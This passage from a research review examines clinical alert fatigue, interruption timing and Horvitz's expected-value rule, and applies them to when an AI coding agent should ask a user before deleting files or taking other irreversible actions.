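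Embi and Leonard (2012), *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find a decline. They tracked how 178 physicians responded over 36 weeks to alerts inviting them to refer patients to a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%, or by 2.7% per time period. Ancker and colleagues give the period as one week, while Health Data Management's *Study*, a trade-press summary, gives it as two. Two weeks fits better, because a 2.7% fall every two weeks would take the rate from 50% to about 31% over the 36 weeks, while the same fall every week would take it to about 19%.

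The physicians were randomly assigned to receive the alerts, but no group received the same alerts less often, so the decline does not come from a randomised comparison. Referrals fell much further than responses, from about 33% to 9%. If both rates are shares of the alerts, about two thirds of responses led to a referral at the start but only a quarter at the end. Loss of attention alone would not explain why physicians who still responded became less likely to refer. They may have already referred the most suitable patients, or learned who was likely to be eligible or interested, so this well-known example of fatigue over time may partly reflect good judgement.

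The UCLA study found a stronger relationship with past exposure. Murad and colleagues counted all the non-medication alerts each physician had seen in the 90 days before a visit, then divided the visits into four groups of similar size.

| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted probability of using the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
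| More than 720 | 20% |

The odds in the highest group were 0.38 times those in the lowest (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.42). The timing also suggests that other alerts contributed to the decline. Physicians used the depression alert in 50% to 60% of visits each month until mid-2019. In June 2019 the average number of competing alerts in those visits doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2, and use of the depression alert then fell gradually over many months, starting well before the pandemic. Simple overload should have reduced use at once, so the gradual decline fits better with habituation, or with distrust that spread from other alerts to this one.

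However, physicians who see more patients also see more alerts, and the analysis did not adjust for the number of patients. Murad and colleagues found similar results when they compared each physician's responses at different times, which rules out fixed differences between physicians. But the model did not include the calendar date, so anything else that changed after mid-2019 could appear as an effect of exposure. The study also counted only clicks inside the alert, so a physician who treated the depression but ignored the alert would count as not having responded.

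Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital for 18 months after it introduced a system that displayed medication alerts beside the order. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12, and the increase was larger for doctors who received more alerts. This is an odd pattern for habituation, which should be fastest in the first weeks. The number of alerts also rose after about a year, and the extra alerts may have been less useful. The researchers did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

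### Repetition and habit

For *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* (2011), Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues shadowed 46 doctors in 14 hospital teams. Senior doctors strongly influenced which drugs patients received but rarely used the ordering software, so an alert could easily reach someone who had not made the decision. Members of the group later recalled from their fieldwork that about half of the orders set off at least one alert, and that doctors overrode most alerts and rarely read them. In a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts unread.

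Dismissing alerts unread does not fit well with the idea that doctors judge each one on its merits, though they may recognise an alert without reading it. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, a 2022 study, tried to measure how much of this dismissal is habit. It followed 1,152 physicians in Singapore after their hospitals introduced an alert about urinary catheters that had been in place for a long time. The physicians dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts, most of them within three seconds. The average time they spent on an alert fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

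The researchers gave each physician a habit score H, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

new H = H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly habits form. With α = 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to about 0.40. When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α.

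But this score is a weighted average of the physician's past choices, with recent ones counting most. Any lasting reason to dismiss the alert would also make past dismissals predict future ones. The alert's design made this more likely, because a dismissed alert came back every time the physician opened the patient's record, and the average patient set off about 35 alerts. A physician who had decided that the patient still needed the catheter, but did not enter a reason, would have to dismiss the same alert repeatedly. The fall in reading time could also have occurred because physicians already knew what the alert contained.

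Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, had more control over which alerts people saw. They asked 127 university students, most of whom could not have known much about the drugs, to enter 60 prescriptions from a task sheet. Depending on their group, students saw alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the prescriptions, and the researchers also varied how many alerts pointed to a real error. Every student then entered 20 more prescriptions and saw the same ten alerts.

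| Alert rate in the first phase | Median time on each alert in the second phase | Correct responses in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent about a third less time on each one but were no less accurate. The researchers suggest that these students had learned they could finish the task without reading the alerts, but practice explains the result at least as well. The first group had seen only about six alerts before the second phase, compared with 48 for the third group, so the first group was still learning how the alerts worked. The share of relevant alerts in the first phase made no difference to speed or accuracy. This doesn't count against learned distrust, because nobody told the students whether their responses were right, and they had little opportunity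 to find out how reliable the alerts were.

The clearest evidence of habituation comes from computer security warnings. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at repeated warnings, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which changed their appearance each time.

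People need less effort to process anything they have just seen, so a weaker response in visual areas does not prove that they will make worse decisions. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Anderson and colleagues, therefore tested behaviour as well as attention. Over a five-day working week, brain scans and eye tracking showed that attention to warnings declined but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded fewer warnings as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

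Habituation specifically predicts both the recovery after a break and the benefit of a new appearance. Distrust and overload explain that benefit less well, because changing a warning's appearance doesn't make it more accurate or reduce anyone's workload. These results show that habituation can change what people do, but not how often it is the reason doctors dismiss drug alerts, because a doctor usually knows far more about a prescription than a phone user does about an app.

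### Alarms that are usually false

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues used video to observe 36 nurses for 210 hours. Of the bedside monitor alarms about a patient's condition, 99% on the ordinary ward and 87% in intensive care were non-actionable, meaning that they were incorrect or required no intervention. When no clinician was in the room, nurses took longer to respond to an alarm if the same patient had set off more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

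The analysis compared each nurse's responses with that nurse's other responses, so the result is not just due to slower nurses having patients with more alarms. It fits habituation and learned distrust, but nurses may also have been right to wait. If a child has set off 80 needless alarms in two hours, perhaps because of a loose sensor, the next one is probably needless too. Nurses may also have been slower because other patients needed attention, and the researchers called for studies that measure workload at the same time. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of portable monitors, also found studies that linked frequent false alarms to reduced responsiveness. Some nurses had switched off or avoided alarms because they had found them exhausting.

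### Signs of selective judgement

Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If clinicians override all types at similarly high rates, fatigue is a likely explanation, whereas large differences suggest that clinicians are still distinguishing among them. The differences are often large, as in the Boston intensive care units, where prescribers overrode nearly all kidney alerts but very few about drugs unsuitable for older patients. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, found that the type of alert affected acceptance in all seven studies it lists on the question, but that studies of alert frequency gave contradictory results.

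This check can't settle the matter alone. Override rates could differ widely between types of alert because people had become habituated to a common type but still noticed a rare one. The rates could also be uniformly high because every type of alert was poor.

Differences between patients are more informative, because the same type of alert can matter much more for one patient than for another. In the UCLA study, the odds that a physician would use the alert were about 60% higher for a patient whose depression score was ten points higher. Physicians used it less when the patient had already been diagnosed with depression or recently been prescribed an antidepressant. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that physicians at a Seoul emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill.

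*Factors associated with medication warning acceptance for hospitalized adults* (2015) found that clinicians at an academic medical center were less likely to accept warnings for older patients, for those with longer stays and for high-risk drugs. The clinicians may have neglected the most important warnings, or sicker patients may have needed high-risk drugs more often.

Clinicians may also override some alerts because they already know the information in them. Nurse practitioners in the New York clinics accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, compared with 0.2% for physicians, although both groups used the same software. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and may therefore learn more from an alert. But nurse practitioners may also be more inclined to follow guidelines, and the researchers didn't check which group made better decisions.

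### Whether people make worse decisions

A chart review of interaction alerts for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, comes closer to testing for fatigue in the strict sense. As Ancker and colleagues describe the study, expert reviewers identified the inappropriate overrides and found only one factor associated with them, the number of noncritical alerts the clinician received at the same time. Overload would explain this. Clinicians correctly dismissing irrelevant alerts can't be the explanation, because the reviewers had judged these overrides to be wrong. But patients who set off many alerts at once are often complicated to treat, which could itself lead to more mistakes.

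The student experiment found no loss of accuracy after frequent alerts, but it lasted only one session, and its participants were not caring for patients. Researchers could test this more directly by planting cases, as radiology researchers did when they added cancers to a hospital's screening workload, and measuring whether people catch fewer of them as alerts accumulate.

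## When an interruption is worth its cost

Even a correct alert can do harm, because it takes people away from something else. McFarlane (2002) gives an extreme example in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*. An air traffic controller in Detroit interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew during their preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the wing flaps in the wrong position, and crashed. They needed the controller's message, but receiving it at a better moment or being reminded to resume the checklist might have helped.

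### What an interruption costs

The most direct measure of lost time is the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action back on the original task. Since people may also work more slowly after that, researchers often compare how long the whole task takes with and without interruptions. A few seconds' notice before an interruption can shorten the lag, because it lets people memorize what they were about to do.

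Researchers measure errors by counting mistakes in the original task, including skipped steps, and mistakes in handling the interruption itself. The second kind matters more for safety alerts, but *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) points out that earlier research had concentrated on mistakes in the original task.

Stress is harder to measure, and researchers often rely on questionnaires. McFarlane asked people to rate their anxiety after an experiment on interruptions, and their ratings were almost unrelated to how well they had performed, so people who feel calm may still be making mistakes. Interruptions can also improve performance. In one set of experiments that McFarlane reviews, they improved it on simple tasks and reduced it on complex ones.

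### Four ways to coordinate interruptions

McFarlane distinguishes four methods, using the example of someone who steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents look for information that could affect the mission:

- **Immediate:** an agent interrupts as soon as it finds something, and the operator must stop steering to deal with it.
- **Negotiated:** the agent signals that it has found something, and the operator decides when or whether to look.
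- **Mediated:** another program decides when the agents may interrupt.
- **Scheduled:** the agents may interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

An interruptive drug alert is an immediate interruption. A coding agent's approval request is closer to a negotiated one, because the user can finish something else before answering, although the agent may be idle until then.

To compare the methods, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce on the stretcher at three different places to survive. The interruptions were small puzzles in which players matched shapes or colours, with 80 puzzles in each four-and-a-half-minute session. Each puzzle hid the game completely while the diplomats kept falling.

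In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced each puzzle and players chose when to open it. The mediated version generally held puzzles back until few diplomats were in the air, and the scheduled version released them every 25 seconds. Players saved fewer diplomats with each of the four methods than they did without interruptions. The table shows which methods did best and worst.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
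|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Accuracy on puzzles | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Puzzles completed | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Promptness on puzzles | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best method overall, except when small delays in handling the interruption are critical, in which case immediate interruption is better. Seventeen players liked the negotiated version best, but five liked it least of the four.

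The poor result for scheduled interruptions may not apply to most office work. Puzzles arrived fast enough for about seven to build up every 25 seconds, and players had to finish them all before they could see the game again. A programmer who spends five minutes answering a batch of questions will usually find the code unchanged.

Mediation also requires someone to supervise the mediator, as McFarlane notes, and the experiment did not include that work. An automatic reviewer that decides which of an agent's actions a person should see needs supervision too.

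### Waiting for a natural break

A mediator needs a way to predict when an interruption will do the least damage. Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey built software that held notifications until the user reached a breakpoint, such as the end of one part of a task. In their tests, people reacted faster and with less frustration to these notifications than to ones that appeared immediately.

Jenkins and colleagues tested whether timing also affects how people respond to security messages. They taught 24 people which permissions a browser extension could safely request and which were malicious, then had them accept or reject requests while lying in a brain scanner. The participants responded wrongly to 22.9% of the requests that appeared while they were trying to remember a seven-digit code, but to only 8.8% of those that appeared after they had recalled it. With no code to remember, they got 7.4%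 wrong, which was not significantly different from 8.8%.

The second experiment was more realistic. The researchers paid 856 people to watch a short video online, describe it and copy a confirmation code to another page. At one of nine moments, each person saw a message from Google Chrome offering to remove unwanted software.

| When the message appeared | Ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
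| While waiting for the website to process the video | 24.5% |
| After the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| When switching to another website | 46.3% |
| While moving to close the window | 74.5% |
| While typing | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| While transferring the code | 87.2% |

People ignored the message much less often between tasks than during them, and even less often when they had nothing to do but wait. They also moved the mouse more slowly and less directly when the message was better timed, which suggests they were reading it.

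However, the researchers counted any click as a response, including "Dismiss", because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message after deciding that it might itself be malware. The online experiment therefore shows that good timing gets people to respond, while the evidence that it also helps them choose correctly comes from the smaller laboratory study.

The best moment for an AI agent to ask for approval may depend on what the user is doing. Someone watching the agent and waiting for it to finish is much like someone waiting for a page to load. Someone who has started writing an email in the meantime is more like the people Jenkins and colleagues interrupted while they were typing.

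### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Good timing makes a question less disruptive, but some questions aren't worth asking at any time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for identifying them. It describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and start filling in an appointment.

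Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected value of each option is:

p × (value if the user wants the action) + (1 − p) × (value if the user does not)

The program should choose the option with the highest expected value. This usually means doing nothing if p is low and acting if p is high. Asking is best somewhere in between, provided that it disrupts the user little enough.

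For example, suppose that a coding agent finds a folder of files that look unused and could delete it. The possible losses, measured in minutes of the user's time, are as follows:

- If the agent deletes files the user wanted to keep, recovering them takes 120 minutes.
- If it leaves files the user wanted to delete, the user loses 10 minutes dealing with them later.
- If it asks, the interruption costs 2 minutes whatever the answer.

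The other outcomes cost nothing. Since these are losses, the best option is the one with the lowest expected value.

| Probability that the user wants the files deleted | Delete | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 2 | 1 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 60 | 2 | 5 | Ask |
| 95% | 6 | 2 | 9.5 | Ask |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2 | 9.9 | Delete |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p > 2, which means p is above 20%. It is better than deleting when 120(1 − p) > 2, which means p is below about 98.3%. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 20% and about 98.3%.

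If the user is concentrating hard and an interruption takes up 5 minutes of their time, the range in which the agent should ask narrows to between 50% and 95.8% sure. If it takes up more than about 9.2 minutes, asking is never the best option. But if the files have no backup and losing them would waste 100 hours, a 2-minute question is worthwhile unless the agent is more than about 99.97% sure.

This calculation assumes that the user always answers correctly. That is reasonable when a program asks whether someone wants to schedule a meeting, but less so when an agent asks about a command the user may not understand. Suppose the user mistakenly approves half of the deletions they don't want. Asking then has an expected loss of 2 + 60(1 − p) minutes, and is the best option only when p is between about 88.6% and 96.7%. When p is 50%, asking was the best option under the original assumption,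 but now the agent should leave the files alone. An unreliable reviewer is therefore a reason for the agent to ask less often and to leave files alone more often.

Horvitz also considered timing. LookOut's users tended to spend longer reading long messages before they scheduled anything, so the program waited longer before offering to help. When it could not identify a meeting's time, it displayed the most relevant week in the calendar. An agent could similarly move files it is unsure about to a temporary folder, which would make a mistake much easier to correct.

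The rule works well only if the numbers it uses are accurate. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right will ask too rarely, even if it follows the rule perfectly. Horvitz let users set their own values or thresholds, but did not test whether people got more done with LookOut than without it.

### An alert that more than doubled prescribing

Interrupting is most justified when people often miss something useful and can act on a reminder at once. The BETTER CARE-HF trial tested such a reminder for patients whose hearts pumped weakly. Drugs called mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists (MRAs) can prolong these patients' lives, but about 65% to 75% of eligible patients do not receive them, according to *Building Electronic Tools To Enhance and Reinforce CArdiovascular REcommendations for Heart Failure*, a 2025 presentation by Mukhopadhyay, the trial's lead investigator.

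The trial included 2,211 patients at more than 60 outpatient practices in one health system. The researchers randomly assigned cardiologists to three groups. In the first, an alert appeared at the top of an eligible patient's record during the visit, with the relevant test results and an order for the drug already selected. In the second, cardiologists received periodic messages between visits listing several eligible patients. The third group provided usual care.

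| Group | Patients newly prescribed an MRA |
|---|---|
| Alert during the visit | 29.6% |
| Periodic message | 15.6% |
| Usual care | 11.7% |

The alert led to one extra prescription for every 5.6 patients, while the message led to one for every 25.6. After adjustment for differences between cardiologists, patients in the alert group were 2.53 times as likely to receive the drug as those in usual care (95% confidence interval 1.77 to 3.62).

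The alert seemed to help the busiest doctors most. Among the third of cardiologists with the most visits, 31.2% of patients in the alert group received a new prescription, compared with 5.5% in usual care. For the other cardiologists, the figures were 28.2% and 14.8%. Mukhopadhyay suggests that tools that save time and mental effort may be especially useful in busy practices.

During pilot testing, one cardiologist ignored the periodic messages because they listed so many patients. Another asked for the date of each patient's next visit, since there was little point in studying a case without knowing when the patient was coming in. The researchers revised both tools after the pilot interviews, but the periodic message still reached doctors when they had no patient in front of them.

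The trial does not isolate the effect of timing, because the alert also concerned one patient instead of a list. It also does not show that interruptive alerts work in general. The researchers excluded patients for whom the drug was likely to be unsafe, such as those with high potassium or very low blood pressure, so this alert was probably much more relevant than most. They measured prescriptions, not deaths, so Mukhopadhyay's estimate that similar gains across the United States would save more than 3,500 lives a year assumes that the extra prescriptions would help patients as much as those in earlier drug trials did.

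### An alert that did not help patients

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors often miss. They randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to the alert or usual care. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the record. Once a clinician indicated that they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the software hid the pop-up from them for 48 hours.

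The alert changed care slightly. For example, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had intravenous fluids ordered within a day, compared with 34.8% in usual care. But within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so a large overall benefit is unlikely.

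The result at the two non-teaching hospitals was more worrying. There, 59 patients (15.6%) in the alert group died, compared with 33 (8.6%) in usual care, a relative risk of 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk of death was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06).

This is a reason to monitor alerts for harm, but it does not prove that the alert caused any deaths. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare individual hospitals, and they added a formal test for differences before alerts began at the two hospitals in question. But they chose to group hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, so a large difference in one split could be due to chance. They also did not adjust for multiple comparisons, and the non-teaching hospitals had only 765 patients.

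The changes in care that the researchers measured also did not seem to explain the deaths. Alerts could have distracted staff from more urgent problems or prompted unsuitable treatment, but the trial did not show that either happened. Still, the difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals was large enough (p = 0.001 for deaths) that dismissing it would be unwise. The ethics boards had classified the trial as minimal risk and waived consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect patients' welfare.

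Other research on kidney alerts is mixed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. With alerts, kidney injury was less likely to get worse, but patients were more likely to receive dialysis. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials were less favourable.

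The kidney alert told clinicians about a problem and offered tests, but unlike with the heart-failure alert, there was no proven treatment for them to order. In a later trial with more than 5,000 patients, Wilson's group instead alerted clinicians when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could make it worse. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that clinicians stopped significantly more of these drugs, and that outcomes improved in a subgroup of patients. This is weaker evidence than an improvement among all patients would be, but it suggests that alerts are more useful when they identify something specific to change.

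### Which decisions can wait for a batch

Batching saves time when much of each interruption is spent switching tasks. If each switch takes 90 seconds and each decision takes another 30, ten separate interruptions take 20 minutes, but a single batch of ten decisions takes 6.5 minutes. Batching is worthwhile only if the 13.5 minutes saved outweigh the harm from delay, and if people examine each decision as carefully in a list as they would alone. They may be less careful with a list, as was the cardiologist who ignored a long one.

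A decision can't wait if the delay could allow serious harm. A warning about a dangerous drug combination must reach someone before the patient takes the drugs, and a security operations centre should not hold an alert about an active intruder for a weekly meeting. A list of computers running outdated versions of Java could reasonably wait for that meeting if the organisation already knows about them and has accepted the risk.

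Other decisions aren't urgent but are best made at a particular time. For example, the trial suggests that a reminder to consider a heart-failure drug should appear while the patient is present and the doctor can prescribe it. Sending these reminders in a daily batch might spare the doctor a few interruptions but result in many fewer prescriptions.

For AI agents, the same reasoning suggests asking before an action that the user could not easily reverse, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. If an agent edits a separate copy of a project and its work affects nothing outside that copy, the user can review all the edits at the end and discard any that are wrong. But an early mistake may make everything built on it useless. An agent that is unsure which database to use, for example, should probably ask before it writes a thousand lines of code for one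 of them, even though the user could delete every line.

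## Fewer alerts, ranked alerts and forced stops

Hospitals have tried to get better responses to alerts by removing the least useful ones, ranking the rest by severity, sending some to pharmacists instead of doctors, and using patients' records to filter out false ones. They have also made alerts harder to dismiss by requiring a reason for each override or blocking the order. Blocking orders has the best evidence of changing what doctors prescribe, but in the main trial it also left some patients without drugs they needed. For the other remedies, researchers have mostly measured how many alerts appear or how often people accept them, rather than whether patients are safer.

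### Removing low-value alerts

A few alerts usually cause most of the interruptions. At Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, 25 of nearly 170 interruptive alerts for doctors and other providers produced 90% of the alert volume, according to *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro and colleagues, 2020). At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of the overrides counted in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025).

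The Ohio team concentrated on its top 25 alerts, some of which had simple faults. One had appeared several hundred times for a single patient because it would stop only when a nurse completed a particular record, and doctors could not learn this from the alert. Others went to radiologists and pathologists, whom the software classed as physicians but who often could not take the requested action. The team corrected these faults, made the alerts shorter and clearer, and switched one off. Interruptive alerts fell 39%, from 7,250 a week to 4,400.

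The team did not report whether providers accepted more of the remaining alerts, and it did not measure patient outcomes. It did check whether two of the alerts had any effect. After it switched off a reminder to review the tobacco history of patients aged 13 and over, providers reviewed tobacco history as often as before. But after it made a reminder to sign admission orders less persistent, the share signed within 24 hours fell slightly.

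Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed alerts through a contest called Clickbusters, described in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022). Over two rounds of about three months, 24 participants examined 84 alerts and competed for gift cards and a trophy. They left 32 alerts unchanged, modified 42 and turned off 10. The contest cut the number of times alerts appeared each week by about 71,000, or 15%, from about 488,000.

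A single unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 57% of that reduction. More than nine in ten of the original alerts were non-interruptive, so many of those removed may never have required a click. Clinicians accepted 9.1% of the interruptive alerts before the contest, but McCoy and colleagues don't report the rate afterwards.

The acceptance rate can rise a great deal after a clean-up even if clinicians act on fewer alerts in total. One hospital system cut the volume of seven interruptive alerts by 74%, and the share on which clinicians acted rose from 32.6% to 72.6%. For every 100 alerts before the change, clinicians had acted on about 33; afterwards there were 26 alerts, and they acted on about 19. They may therefore have taken fewer useful actions, unless many of the earlier actions were repeated responses to the same problem.

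The case for removal is stronger if a small share of alerts provides most of the benefit. In one model of outpatient prescribing, based on an expert panel's estimates, it took 331 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event, and 10% of alerts accounted for 60% of the events prevented. But hospitals can't remove all the others. Of the eight long-standing alerts that Mayo staff overrode most, four existed to meet regulatory requirements.

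A hospital also has to keep repeating the exercise. In April 2023 a Mayo alert about isolating infected patients suddenly began to appear much more often. Nobody had changed the alert, but the clinic had ended universal masking at around that time. New software can cause problems too. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) report in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* that drug interaction alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital became less effective after the hospital moved to a commercial record system.

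### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital can make minor alerts less intrusive instead of removing them. Nidhi Shah and colleagues tried this in 31 Boston-area practices, where only alerts of high or critical severity interrupted the clinician. Over six months, 71% of the 18,115 alerts did not interrupt anyone, and clinicians accepted 67% of the 5,182 that did.

The 67% acceptance rate is far above the usual rate, but the study had no comparison group, and the figure leaves out the minor alerts, which did not interrupt clinicians. If all 18,115 alerts had interrupted them, and they had accepted the same serious alerts and dismissed every minor one, the rate would have been 19%. The design spared clinicians about 13,000 interruptions, but the 67% does not show that they became more attentive.

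*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts from two academic medical centers that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One center displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other did not.

| Severity of interaction | Accepted, with tiers | Accepted, without tiers |
|---|---|---|
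| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital used hard stops for the most severe interactions, so its 100% acceptance rate doesn't show whether clinicians paid attention to those alerts. The moderately severe alerts are a better test. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide with nearly identical figures, suggests that clinicians at the tiered hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. This is plausible, but with only two hospitals and no random assignment, another difference between them could be the cause.

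If a hospital moves an alert to the lowest tier, clinicians may ignore it almost completely. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that one hospital's system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level and 54.2% at the warning level, but only 0.99% of the 52,146 it flagged with a reminder. The three levels covered different problems, so the gap may not be due only to how the alerts were displayed. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* also found that clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts than to non-interruptive ones. However, all four studies of non-interruptive alerts in Bell and colleagues' review found better prescribing, though none was randomised.

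Ranking also works only if the top tier contains the alerts that matter most. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had classed as very severe. Nearly half of them concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of the alerts, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. Severity labels usually describe how bad an interaction could be, not how likely it is to harm the particular patient.

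### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles to learn which alert designs lead prescribers to accept alerts most often. Some researchers counted only the buttons prescribers clicked in the alert, while others also searched the record for later changes, such as a lower dose. Three studies used both methods, and the second method gave acceptance rates about twice as high. The main comparison therefore covers only the 22 studies that used the second method.

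In 15 of these, the software interrupted prescribers with pop-ups, and they accepted an average of 38.7% of the alerts. In the other seven, they accepted 61.6%. Four of those seven sent the alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber. Hussain and colleagues concluded that using pharmacists was the only common alternative that seemed to raise acceptance. Severity tiers, buttons for common corrections and required override reasons did not seem to help. The finding on tiers conflicts with the comparison of two hospitals, but neither result is strong, because in both cases the hospitals differed in many other ways.

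Pharmacists may word their advice more politely than a pop-up does, and they can handle details that would distract a doctor. They also discard irrelevant alerts before the doctor hears about them, which alone could explain why doctors accept pharmacists' advice more often than alerts. At the teaching hospital with the 38,409 alerts, prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations. But pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, so about 2.5% of those reviews led to an accepted recommendation.

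Doctors benefit from not seeing the other alerts, but somebody still has to read them. That hospital's pharmacists reviewed about 31 overrides for every recommendation they made. They could develop alert fatigue too, and a pharmacist was one of the safeguards that failed to stop the antibiotic overdose at UCSF. The pharmacist studies in the review covered subjects such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with poor kidney function, so the approach may not work as well for other alerts.

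### Filtering alerts with patient data

Software can filter out some irrelevant alerts by using more of the patient's record. The same teaching hospital had false alerts partly because its software checked for interacting drugs over too long a period and did not use information such as the patient's QT interval.

Allergy alerts are an obvious candidate for this kind of filter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers 101,492 alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.

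In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug being ordered, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy went into the record. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

The researchers did not test this, and the higher figure looks risky because it includes the 18% of alerts in which the patient had received the drug only before somebody recorded the allergy. For some of those patients, the earlier dose may have caused the reaction, and the filter would then hide alerts they need. The lower figure is more defensible, but the researchers did not check how patients fared after the later doses, so some may not have tolerated the drug.

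The published counts allow a rough check of the broader filter, which would suppress every alert about a drug the patient had received before. It would have removed 70% of all alerts and 67% of the ones that prescribers accepted (718 of 1,074). By this measure, the filter is hardly better than removing alerts at random. The measure is imperfect because nobody reviewed whether prescribers had accepted the right alerts.

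A machine-learning filter could combine many more details about the patient, but it would need to learn from something better than prescribers' past behaviour. At the Birmingham hospital, a filter that predicted an override every time would have been right for 98.9% of alerts, but it would have suppressed all 1,074 that prescribers accepted. High accuracy at predicting overrides therefore does not show that a filter is safe. Its developers should also report how many necessary alerts it would have suppressed, as the developers of the AACT system did for security alerts. Ideally, independent experts would judge a sample of the suppressed alerts.

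### The warfarin trial

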